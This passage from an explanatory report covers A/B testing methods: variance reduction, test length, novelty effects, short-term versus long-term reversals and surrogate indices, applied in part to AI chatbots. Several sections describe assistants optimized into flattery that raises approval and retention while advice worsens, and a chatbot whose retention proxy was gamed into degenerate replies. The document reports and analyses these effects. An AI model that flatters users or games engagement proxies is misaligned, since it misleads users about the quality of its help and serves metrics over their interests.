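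CUPED needs earlier data that predicts the outcome. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out that many experiments have no earlier data, or have only data that is uncorrelated with the metric. New users have no history, and nobody can answer a survey about advice before receiving it. If past usage had a correlation of 0.2 with the survey answers, CUPED would remove only 4% of the variance, reducing the number of replies the company needs from 40,000 to 38,400.

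*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) shows that data from the test period can reduce the variance much further. But such methods also work best when a company has plenty of data related to the outcome, so they are likely to help most with frequent behaviour such as visits and clicks, which was already the easiest to measure. Even with less noise, a company must still wait three months to measure a three-month outcome, and return visits still don't measure whether advice was good.

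### How long companies wait

*Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019) drew on 34 experts from 13 organizations that had together tested more than 100,000 product variants in a year. Sigerson and colleagues quote its finding that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The 2026 workshop's range of three days to three months is wide because platforms differ. Social media platforms can sometimes finish an experiment in under a week because people use them often, while travel sites have to wait much longer for bookings.

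At least seven platforms at the workshop or in its published evidence run some single-feature tests for three months or more, but tests that long are the exception. The AI tests with published durations are short, at about a week for Meta's characters and 48 hours for Slingshot's mental-health chatbot. Kohavi and colleagues consider a week the minimum, because people's behaviour varies by day of the week.

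### How the bias builds up

Suppose a company tests a new model on 160,000 users per group. The model makes people send more messages and return slightly more often, but its advice turns out slightly worse. The table shows the company's chance of detecting each effect, again assuming that 2% of users answer the survey.

| Metric | True effect, in standard deviations | People measured per group | Chance of detecting it |
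|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | +0.05 | 160,000 | almost 100% |
| Return within a week | +0.01 | 160,000 | 81% |
| Survey on how the advice turned out | −0.02 | 3,200 | 12% |

If the company tested 20 such models, it would find a statistically significant increase in return visits for about 16 of them and a statistically significant decline in advice quality for only two or three. Most of the models would therefore look like clear improvements, even if everyone involved were careful and acting in good faith.

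Incentives can make the problem worse. Kohavi and colleagues write that many projects at Bing had incentives to increase its share of searches and its revenue per search. A team that must show results each quarter has good reason to work on changes whose effects a two-week test can detect. OpenAI's two-month goal for daily active users may have had a similar effect, since slower outcomes could hardly have counted towards it.

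Stopping a test early is risky because early results are noisy, and people who want a feature to succeed can easily read them too generously. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that, in a 21-day test of a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the final result. They also graph a test in which both groups had the same product. A key metric started well below zero and climbed steadily for four days, so a hopeful team might have expected it to turn positive by day six, but it settled near zero as more data came in.

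If a team checks the results after each tenth of the planned users and stops as soon as they are significant, a change with no effect has about a 19% chance, rather than 5%, of being mistaken for a real gain or loss. Some statistical methods allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. But according to Sigerson and colleagues, teams typically end ordinary experiments when the effects are very large. Some of those effects will be large partly by luck.

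Even without early stopping, choosing winners by statistical significance inflates their estimated gains. This is the winner's curse, which also inflated the gains in Ash's tests, and low power makes it worse. Suppose the company tests the change that raises return visits by half a point with 20,000 users per group instead of 160,000. The standard error is then 0.5 points, so an estimate has to reach 0.98 points to be significant, almost twice the true effect. Only 17% of such tests would show a significant gain, and their estimates would average about 1.25 points, two and a half times the true effect. With 160,000 users per group, the exaggeration would be only about 12%.

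Low power also raises the share of apparent gains that are false. If 10 of 100 ideas produce the half-point gain and the other 90 do nothing, tests with 80% power find about eight real gains and two false ones. With 17% power, they find about two of each. Kohavi (2022) warns that experiments with low power are not trustworthy, and recommends repeating tests with surprising results and combining the data. Managers therefore also have a legitimate reason to distrust slow metrics, because a significant survey result may well be a fluke in a test sized for return visits.

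A short test also over-represents heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include all the heavy users but only about 50 of the light ones, so heavy users would make up two thirds of the sample.

Running the test for a week would almost eliminate the bias in their example, because nearly everyone would have visited by then. The bias lasts longer when many people visit rarely. If an assistant has 200,000 daily users and 800,000 who open it about once a month, daily users are 20% of the total but would be 54% of the people in a one-week test and 40% in a two-week test.

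This can change the decision as well as the size of the effect. If a chattier model raised satisfaction by two points among daily users and lowered it by one point among occasional users, the one-week average could rise by about 0.6 points even though the average across all users fell by 0.4. A company might reasonably give more weight to people who use the product more, but it should do so deliberately.

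Wang and colleagues show that when there are many very light users, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias. They propose a correction that compares the full result with results that leave out one day at a time. In a simulated 14-day test, the ordinary estimate was about 7% too high on average, while the corrected one was within 1% of the true value. The method assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, which makes it a poor fit for tests of AI models, where companies are often trying to change how often people visit.

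Restricting the analysis to people who have used the new version for many days doesn't solve the problem either. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Novelty and Primacy* that those people are probably the most engaged users.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a change is harmless. In the example with worse advice, the survey would most likely show no significant difference, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the new model increases return visits without making the advice worse. Even if the measured difference were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.049 to +0.049 standard deviations, which includes a harm more than twice as large as the real one. *A Dirty Dozen*, which draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, reports that misinterpretations of metrics recurred and could have cost the business millions of dollars.

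A company can guard against this mistake by deciding in advance how much harm it would accept, and launching only if the confidence interval excludes anything worse. This rule stops the company from treating a lack of evidence of harm as reassurance, but slow outcomes remain as hard to measure as before. If a change is truly harmless, ruling out a harm of 0.02 standard deviations with 80% power still takes about 40,000 replies per group.

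### The case for quick tests

Most ideas fail, which is a strong argument for testing them quickly. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. At that rate, a team running one test at a time would find about 17 improvements a year with one-week tests, but only one or two with three-month tests. A company that runs many tests at once loses less by waiting, but each team still has to wait for a result before building on it.

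Quick tests also let a company withdraw a faulty change sooner. In one search experiment, a bug gave Bing's users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had still not fully recovered. Leaving the bug in longer would probably have done more damage. Sadeghi and colleagues describe how Microsoft cut short a test of a new button on its news homepage because the rise in clicks seemed to come from confused users.

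These examples support stopping bad versions early more than launching good ones early. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks, and prefer to move on to the next idea. A company can follow that advice and still wait for slower evidence before launching a version with good early results. Waiting delays real improvements, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how often early gains shrink or reverse over the following months.

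## How often do short-term and long-term effects disagree?

The effect of a product change often grows or shrinks between the first weeks and several months later. Experts at large online platforms say that an effect rarely switches between positive and negative, though too little public data exists to estimate the percentage. Several known exceptions involve the quality of what people see. The evidence comes from search, social media, streaming and advertising, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

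### How Google measured what users had learned

People change their behaviour as they learn what to expect from a product. Someone who has clicked on several useless ads may start to ignore all ads. Google researchers call this ads blindness. They call the opposite ads sightedness, which is a greater willingness to click after good experiences. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured both on Google's search pages.

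Running an A/B test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months, and the gain in clicks is smaller in the third month than in the first. People may have learned to ignore ads, but the season or an update to the advertising system could also have changed how well the extra ads work. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang write in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that such changes can easily be larger than the learned effect, and that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for them with a statistical model.

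Google solved this by showing both groups the same ads after the test ended, a stage the researchers call the post-period. Because the pages were now identical, any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what they had seen during the test. The researchers also compared the groups under identical conditions before the test to check that the random assignment had worked.

An invented example shows what the post-period adds. A search engine shows 100 ads per 100 searches, and people click 5% of them, for 5 clicks. A test group sees 130 ads. The extra ads are less relevant, so the group clicks only 4.5%, but that still makes 5.85 clicks, a gain of 17%. After three months, the group has learned to skip ads and clicks 3.6%, for 4.68 clicks, 6% fewer than the original 5. In the post-period, both groups see 100 ads. The control group still clicks 5% and the test group clicks 4%,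 so the learned effect is a 20% fall in willingness to click.

The drawback is that this method takes months. Google therefore added a second experiment. Each day, it showed the extra ads to a new random sample of people who normally saw the usual number. Both this sample and the long-term test group saw the extra ads that day, but only the test group had been seeing them for a long time. The difference in behavior between the two groups showed how much the test group had learned so far.

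The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along the curve:

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the eventual learned effect, and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. People became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, meaning how relevant each ad was and how good the page it linked to was.

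Google tracked browser cookies, which identify browsers rather than people and which some users delete. The learned effects it measured could therefore have been peculiar to the cookies that survived for months. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality reliably predicted the effects, which would be hard to explain if the cookies were the cause.

These findings led Google to adjust the auction that selects search ads in 2011, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. Google also cut the number of ads on smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, although a short A/B test might well have shown higher revenue with more ads.

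### Effects that grow or fade

Pandora, a music streaming service, ran a 21-month experiment on the number of ads. The effects were in the same direction at two months and after a year, but Sigerson and colleagues report that they could be more than twice as large after a year.

An underestimate like this can reverse a decision even if the underestimated effect keeps the same sign. Suppose that after two months, extra ads have raised revenue per hour of listening by 3% and reduced listening by 2%. Total revenue is then up about 0.9%. If the loss of listening doubles to 4% over the year while the gain in revenue per hour stays at 3%, total revenue is down about 1.1%. A company that kept the extra ads because of the two-month result would have made the wrong choice.

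LinkedIn's results were less dramatic than Pandora's. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) varied how closely ads followed one another, with about a million members in each group. It used a version of Google's daily re-randomization to separate learned effects from immediate ones. Over about three months, the learned effects on revenue and ad clicks were much smaller than the immediate effects, but most had not yet levelled off and may have grown later. Yan and colleagues think ads in a feed are probably less intrusive than audio ads that interrupt music, which may also explain part of the difference from Pandora.

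Daily users of LinkedIn adapted quickly, while people who had not visited in the past month took much longer. Short tests over-represent heavy users, so a result can look stable within a few weeks, once most people in the test have adapted.

Some effects fade instead. A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that wears off as people get used to a new version. At Pinterest, a test of badges, the small markers that alert people to something new, raised the number of daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. In a test of a new mail button on Microsoft's news homepage, clicks on the button rose 28% and clicks on the whole page rose 4.7%, but the gap between the groups shrank rapidly from day to day. This gain was probably never a real improvement. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to open their email website, as it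 used to, and stopped once they learned that it no longer did.

A primacy effect, the opposite of a novelty effect, grows as people adopt a new feature. YouTube may have seen one when it made its home page recommendations more varied. More people watched at least one video a day, and the increase grew over more than four months.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler way to measure such learning than Google's. They compare the gap between the two groups at two times:

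learned effect = (new version − old version, later) − (new version − old version, earlier)

If the new version gets 10 more clicks per 100 users than the old one in the first week and 4 more in the second, the estimated learned effect is −6. This method needs no extra groups and has more statistical power than Google's, but it assumes that only learning changes the gap between the versions. Google's researchers rejected that assumption for ads, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues say that seasonal changes rarely distort the gap enough to matter. Both may be right about their own products, since demand for advertising varies a lot over the year.

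The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data to avoid them. That would help when a new button briefly confuses users, but would do little about an effect that takes months to develop.

### Effects that change sign

An early gain becomes a loss only if the learned effect is negative and grows larger than the immediate effect. Suppose a change immediately raises daily use by 1%, but also has a learned effect that reaches −1% after a month and eventually −2%. The overall effect is +0.45% after two weeks, zero after a month and −0.75% after three months. If the learned effect eventually reached only −0.6%, the gain would shrink to 0.4% and never reverse. Other things being equal, shrinking gains should therefore be more common than reversals.

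Sigerson and colleagues list several published reversals, including these three:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the notifications that were relevant to them | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group |
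| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | Sessions per user rose for three days | Sessions per user fell below the control group's |

Facebook and YouTube each made changes that looked harmful at first but later turned out well. Either company could have dropped an improvement if it had judged the changes after a few weeks. Facebook also saw the reverse when it switched off some quality checks for some people, who became more active at first and less active later.

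Few details are published. Sigerson and colleagues don't give the size of either effect for Facebook's notifications. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, trace the YouTube figures to Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*. They give no margin of error. A 0.5% difference could be chance in a small test, but YouTube is large enough to measure it precisely.

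The Bing experiment is much better documented. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, studied 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011. They don't name the search engine, but Sigerson and colleagues identify it as Bing. Half of the users got results from an older, less accurate ranking algorithm. For the search "yahoo email", the older algorithm put Yahoo's homepage first and the email page people wanted far from the top.

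Sessions per user rose for three days, but this may have been chance, because the difference between the groups became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, by which time sessions had fallen. The overall harm was also small. Over the whole experiment, people with the worse results used the search engine on 0.3% fewer days, and Song and colleagues found no sign that more of them had given it up completely. One reason the harm was small is that many searches still had the same first few results, which people mostly look at.

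The researchers also report much larger losses, of up to 20% of daily sessions, among about 5,000 people who had been shown some of the worst results. But they picked this group afterwards, based on what people had searched for and when, so the figure doesn't apply to users in general.

Two other metrics showed the damage immediately. Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day as people tried again, and the share of searches that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds fell. Bing could have detected the problem that day, provided it didn't mistake the extra queries for engagement. Part of the disagreement between short-term and long-term results therefore came from the choice of metric, and could be resolved by using different metrics as well as by waiting longer.

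### The case that reversals are rare

Most of the experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues (August 2026) did not see sign reversals between short-term and long-term effects as a widespread problem. They thought reversals seem more common in published work than they are because they make more interesting papers. They named three kinds of product change for which reversals are more likely.

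The first kind of disagreement comes from changes to the quality or relevance of content, and arguably includes all three cases in the table. The experts also named aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* makes a similar point about price rises in general. The last kind involves the timing of price tests at companies such as Airbnb. If a host raises the price of a night in August, fewer people may book it during a test in May, but somebody may still book it at the higher price in July.

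Several companies' records support the experts' view. Google found that short-term effects usually point in the right direction, and Netflix also found strong agreement when it compared 200 tests. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues add that several platforms have kept some users on feeds sorted mainly by date rather than by the usual predicted engagement. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years.

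The same 2012 paper describes a bug that made Bing's results worse but raised queries and revenue in a short test. Kohavi and colleagues present it as a case where short-term and long-term goals "diverge diametrically". But they inferred the long-term loss by reasoning that customers would eventually prefer a competitor, so the bug isn't an observed reversal and doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding.

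Microsoft also counted a reversal only if both results were statistically significant, which is a demanding standard. Suppose a change has a true early effect of 2.8 standard errors, which a test detects 80% of the time, and a true later effect of one standard error in the opposite direction, which a test detects only 17% of the time. If the two measurements are independent, Microsoft would detect both effects in only about 14% of such cases. Most of these reversals would look like gains that had faded. The Bing experiment with worse search results wouldn't count either, because the early rise in sessions wasn't significant.

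### Why the true rate is unknown

Nobody can calculate a rate of reversals from the published cases, because they weren't a random sample of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is scarce and ask for a catalogue of how effects develop over time. The consensus of 26 experts is useful because many of them have seen experiments that their companies never published, but it is still a judgment based on the experiments those companies chose to continue.

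Long tests are expensive, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Teams are also more likely to stop a test early if the results look bad. If YouTube had abandoned its change after three weeks because watch time fell, nobody would have learned that watch time recovers. The preference for interesting stories makes reversals look more common than they are, while stopping tests early hides reversals in which bad results later improve. It isn't clear which bias is stronger.

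Even a low rate of disagreement could matter. If 1% of effects reversed, a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would get the sign of the long-term effect wrong 100 times a year. Most of those mistakes might involve trivial changes, but they would matter more if concentrated among changes to quality, as the experts' list suggests they are.

The bigger limitation is that these companies compared business outcomes, such as daily users, time spent and revenue. If a change increases visits in the second week and still does so in the sixth month, the company can forecast visits reliably, but it doesn't know whether people are better informed or happier. A game that people play compulsively could show perfect agreement between short-term and long-term results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment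 to detect, so platforms have far less evidence about whether short-term and long-term effects on those outcomes agree.

Content quality is the exception most relevant to AI assistants. The 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms. Many participants reported that posts with higher quality scores attracted less engagement. Most platforms still gave quality substantial weight in their rankings, and participants generally believed that many measures of quality increased long-term retention. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like the posts.

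### What carries over to chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem "may exist for chatbots", where the change would be to the model or its system prompt. None of the experiments they cite tested a chatbot's answers. In Chai's 30-day test of companion chatbots, all three reward models increased both conversation length and retention. The two metrics moved in the same direction, but the test was too short to show whether an early gain in either one would reverse over several months.

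The Bing results suggest how a reversal could happen. People who get poor answers may first send more messages to correct them and later ask elsewhere. An assistant that gives accurate but less pleasing answers might show the same pattern as YouTube's change, with use falling at first and rising once people learned to trust the assistant.

Both predictions depend on people noticing the difference in quality, which is easy when they search for an email page but often impossible when they get personal advice. People who never find out that flattering advice was poor have no reason to visit less, so the flattering assistant would get more return visits in a year-long test as well as in a one-week test.

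An AI company could adapt Google's method to study how people learn to respond to flattery. It could give one group a more flattering model for three months, and each day give the same model to a new sample of people who normally use a franker one. If the long-term group responded less well to the flattering answers than the new samples did, that would suggest people learn to discount flattery. The company could also switch everyone to the franker model at the end and compare the groups, but the results would be harder to interpret because some people in the flattered group might leave because they missed the praise. Neither comparison would show whether the model's advice had helped people, so the company would also have to ask them later how it had turned out.

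## Can a short-term metric stand in for a long-term outcome?

A company that can't wait three months for a result can try to predict it. It studies how short-term metrics, such as approval ratings and return visits, have correlated with the long-term outcome, and applies that relationship to a new two-week test. Such predictions have supported good decisions on some platforms. They can also be precise but wrong, especially when a change affects people in ways the short-term metrics don't measure.

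### How a surrogate index works

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang gave this idea its standard form in 2019. Their surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome built from short-term metrics. Let Y be the long-term outcome, S the short-term metrics, and X what the company knew about a user before the test, such as her country. The company uses past data to estimate:

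h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome among past users with short-term metrics s and background x. The company then calculates h for everyone in the new test and compares the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average h with the new version − average h with the old version

Suppose 60% of past users who came back in their second week were still active on day 90, compared with 20% of those who didn't. If a new model raises the second-week return rate from 50% to 55%, the index predicts that day-90 retention will rise from 40% to 42%.

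The estimate is right only if three conditions hold. The new model must affect day-90 retention only through the short-term metrics. No unmeasured factor can affect both those metrics and retention. The relationship between them in the past data must still hold in the new test. Statisticians usually call the first two conditions together surrogacy and the third comparability. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adds that assignment to the groups must be fair, which randomization ensures.

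An unmeasured cause of both the metric and the long-term outcome can mislead a company, even if a product change affects the outcome only through the metric. Suppose retention has been 2 percentage points higher for each extra visit in the first week, but 1.5 of those points arise because people with more free time both visit more and stay longer. A reminder that produces one extra visit doesn't give anyone more free time, so it raises retention by 0.5 points, while the index predicts 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this kind of overestimate.

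Adjusting for users' known characteristics may not be enough. Sigerson and colleagues cite a comparison based on Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, in which many methods that relied on ordinary user records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its sign wrong.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose an AI company has found that each extra percentage point of approval goes with 0.4 points more 90-day retention. An update raises approval by 2 points, so the index predicts that retention will rise by 0.8 points. But the update raised approval partly through flattery, and over the following weeks some users stop trusting the assistant and leave, which lowers retention by 1.5 points. The true effect on retention is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 points, yet the company launches the update because the index predicted a gain.

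Researchers call it the surrogate paradox when a short-term metric gives the wrong sign for the long-term effect, as it did here. The past relationship between approval and retention may have been real, but the index failed because the update also affected retention through trust, which the index didn't include.

The company could add a measure of trust, such as how often users ask the assistant to check its own answer. Adding metrics makes it more plausible that together they capture every way the update affects retention. But this helps only if the loss of trust begins during the test. If a user learns in the second month that her flattering assistant misjudged her business plan, metrics from the first two weeks cannot reflect her disappointment.

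### The 200 tests at Netflix

The simplest surrogate is an autosurrogate, the short-term value of the same metric the company wants to improve in the long term. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) evaluated autosurrogates at Netflix, using tests of 1,098 new versions of the algorithms that personalize what members see. The researchers used each member's daily values from the first 14 days to predict that member's daily average over 63 days. For about 95% of versions, a manager who launched only statistically significant gains would have made the same decision with the prediction as with the full 63 days of data.

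The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because few versions deserved a launch. The index identified 65% of the versions that would have been launched based on the two-month results, and 79% of its picks matched those decisions. Together, the three figures imply that of every 1,000 versions, about 96 would have been launched based on the two-month results and about 79 based on the index, with 62 on both lists. Launching nothing would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

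The index was still useful. None of the versions it selected was significantly harmful after two months, so most of its mistakes were missed opportunities or launches with no clear benefit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed gains, while it could run up to four times as many if tests lasted two weeks. This favours using the index if Netflix has enough additional ideas of the same quality.

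The comparison was also a fairly easy test, because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used for the prediction. Suppose a version raises viewing by one minute a day for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2 minutes a day for seven weeks. Its average effect over the 63 days is still +0.07 minutes a day, so the short-term and long-term results would both be positive even though the effect had reversed.

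*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a much longer period. Once Sigerson and colleagues had more than a month of data, the index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Using the index to decide which customers to target also worked about as well as using the true outcome, although the researchers caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

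Most experts at a 2026 workshop agreed that an autosurrogate, which is the long-term outcome measured over a shorter period, is hard to outperform. They mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term outcome would, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. They also preferred simple surrogates, because managers want to know why a prediction changed and tend to distrust one that nobody can explain.

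The experts named several cases in which autosurrogates do badly. Monthly active users, for example, has no obvious two-week version, and too few people book a trip in two weeks for bookings to be a good guide. Autosurrogates can also fail after a radical change to a product, which could include a new model with a very different personality.

### Precise and wrong

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows how an index can fail without anyone noticing. One of its datasets comes from an experiment in which a retailer randomly chose which of its 64,000 customers to send marketing emails. The short-term metric was whether a customer visited the website, and the outcome was whether they bought something. The retailer recorded both over the same two weeks, so the data can show whether visits capture the emails' whole effect on purchases, but not whether an early result lasts.

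The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%. They also made visitors more likely to buy: 6.4% of visitors in the email group made a purchase, compared with 5.4% in the other group. An index based on visits includes the extra visitors but applies a single purchase rate, roughly 6.15%, to all visitors. It therefore predicts about 0.375 extra purchases per 100 customers (6.1 × 0.0615), while the actual figure was 0.495.

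Chen repeatedly hid the purchases of a random 80% of customers, built the index from the rest, and compared its estimate with the result for all customers. The estimate was 24.9% too low on average. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained the full-sample result in only 7.2% of trials. A diagnostic that compares the index with an estimate based on observed purchases raised a warning in only 11.4% of trials. Purchases were so rare that this second estimate was noisy, so the difference between the two usually looked like chance.

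More data can make this worse. Chen found the same problem in an advertising experiment with about 14 million users, and drew smaller samples from it to see how the results changed with size:

| Users in the sample | Intervals containing the full-sample result | Trials with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 84.7% | 27.0% |
| 100,000 | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 21.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 56.0% |
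| 3,000,000 | 0% | 100% |

The error stayed at roughly half the true effect in every sample, but the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With 300,000 users, the index's error always exceeded its stated margin, and the diagnostic usually failed to detect it.

Chen recommends a method that uses the long-term outcomes of some participants to correct the predictions for everyone. On the email data it was essentially unbiased, but only about 3% more precise than an estimate that ignored website visits. The method also needs some long-term outcomes from the current test, so it can't help a company that must judge 90-day retention after two weeks.

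A biased index can still lead to good decisions, which helps explain why Netflix's results look so much better than Chen's. In simulations of 200 small tests, choosing launches with the index lost about 40% of the gain available to a manager who knew every true effect. The corrected method was too cautious and lost 73%. When Chen made the effects of 10% of the tests change sign in the long term, the index still lost less, at 55% against 72%. But its harmful launches rose from 0.23 to just over 3 per 200 tests. A company that considers a few such launches very damaging might reasonably prefer the corrected method.

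### Learning from past experiments

The workshop's experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records. Each long experiment gives a short-term and a long-term effect, and the company looks for a relationship between the two across many experiments. These experiments show what happened when the company changed something, whereas user records mostly show how heavy users differ from light ones. If earlier updates that made the AI more flattering had raised approval but lowered retention, the experiments could reveal it.

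Chance can create a false pattern, though. A test group that happens to contain many enthusiasts will have high early and later use even if the new version does nothing. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. This works because the new version has the same true effect in both halves, while chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

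The larger obstacle is a lack of suitable experiments. A company needs at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in its surrogate, and usually far more because the effects are small. Netflix had enough experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company used 123 past tests to show that a new combination of metrics led to better launch decisions than its old one. By the time of the paper, Netflix had adopted the new combination and calculated it for 257 tests.

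The experiments also have to be similar. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used the first 20 days of results from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55. They found that treatment effects changed over time differently from the underlying metrics, so a rule that predicts how much people will order may not predict how an effect will change. The relationship between early and late effects also varied among experiments. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 comparisons, it differed significantly between the 50 closest matches to a given result and the rest.

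Hartog and colleagues therefore match each new test to past ones with similar early effects and learn only from those. They report that this method predicts better than simplified versions of the surrogate index. They couldn't test the full index because they had only daily averages, not data on individual users.

### Why AI models strain the method

The standard index was designed for treatments that end, such as job training or a marketing campaign, but a new model stays in place after the test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the index estimates what would happen if people got the new version during the test and then went back to the old one.

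If each week with a flattering model lowers retention by 0.1 points, two weeks of exposure lower it by 0.2 points and twelve weeks by 1.2. To account for continued exposure, Huang and colleagues predict each period's metrics from the previous period's, assuming the new version stays in place, and repeat this step until they reach the date they care about. In two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. But it still requires each period's metrics to capture everything about the update that will matter later.

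Frequent updates also make past data a poor guide to the present. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. A user tracked for 90 days to measure retention during that period would probably have used at least two versions. An index based on such users would describe a mixture of old models, but the company would be applying it to a new one.

The meaning of a metric can also change. When an assistant often fails, a thumbs-up may mostly mean that the answer worked, and each extra point of approval might go with 0.4 points of retention. Once failures are rare, a thumbs-up may depend more on tone, and each extra point might go with only 0.1 points of retention. A 2-point rise in approval would then bring 0.2 points of retention, but the old index would still predict 0.8. In one of Chen's simulations, the relationship shifted after the index was built,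 and the index's 95% intervals covered the true effect only 30.9% of the time.

A company could refit the index after every release, but it would have to wait 90 days for each new set of outcomes, and by then it might have replaced the model again. Autosurrogates may stay accurate for longer, because the link between early and later visits probably depends less on the model than the link between approval and visits does. Nobody has published a test of this for chatbots.

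### What happens when teams aim at a surrogate

A metric can predict well until people start trying to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 has always predicted activity on day 60. If a team sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, and so will the prediction for day 60. But most of the predicted gain won't happen, because many of these users come back for the notification, while past users came back because they liked the product.

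This can happen without any intent to cheat. A team that tests many ideas and keeps those with the highest predicted retention tends to keep ideas whose retention the predictor overestimates. Training a model to maximize the prediction selects for these errors much more strongly.

Slingshot AI encountered this problem in simulations of its chatbot Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained one model to play the user and another to predict from the resulting conversation whether the user would return. They checked the predictions against 16 live experiments. When the predicted and live differences were both statistically significant, they were in the same direction 86% of the time.

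The researchers then had the chatbot choose among several possible replies according to different goals. When it chose replies only to make users agree, predicted retention rose 95% as much as it did with a balanced mix of 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and had fewer insights. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to users revealing less, not feeling better. A team that looked only at predicted retention would have had little reason to prefer the balanced mix.

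The predictor also made a more serious error. One version of the chatbot trained on the balanced mix ended up repeating a filler word, yet its predicted retention rose by 7.0 points, nearly as much as the best version's 7.7. Real users would hardly keep returning to it. The predictor had worked well on ordinary changes to Ash, but that didn't guarantee it would work on behaviour so unlike anything in those experiments. The researchers found the fault by reading the conversations.

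Using simulated users also adds a second prediction. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that their reactions have to predict real people's short-term reactions, which in turn have to predict the long-term outcome. An error in either prediction can make the result wrong.

Slingshot trained a version on the balanced mix and tested it live for three weeks, with about 6,700 users per group. The version raised next-day retention by 2.15 points and seven-day retention by 2.60 points. So a company can get more of the outcome it wants by optimizing for a combination of signals, provided it checks the result with real users.

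### Has any AI firm published a surrogate for user benefit?

No AI company appears to have published a surrogate for whether its assistant benefits people. Slingshot's comes closest, but it predicts retention. The company wanted to use changes in scores on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms, but too many people find it a burden or drop out before answering it again.

Zhu and colleagues defend retention by arguing that people have to come back to benefit, and cite research in which heavier users of Ash improved more on the questionnaire. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using the app. If so, a change that increased use might not improve their symptoms.

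Meta's published metrics are less closely tied to user benefit. Han and colleagues rewarded hearts, and Nie and colleagues measured engagement. Both could rise just because users enjoy praise.

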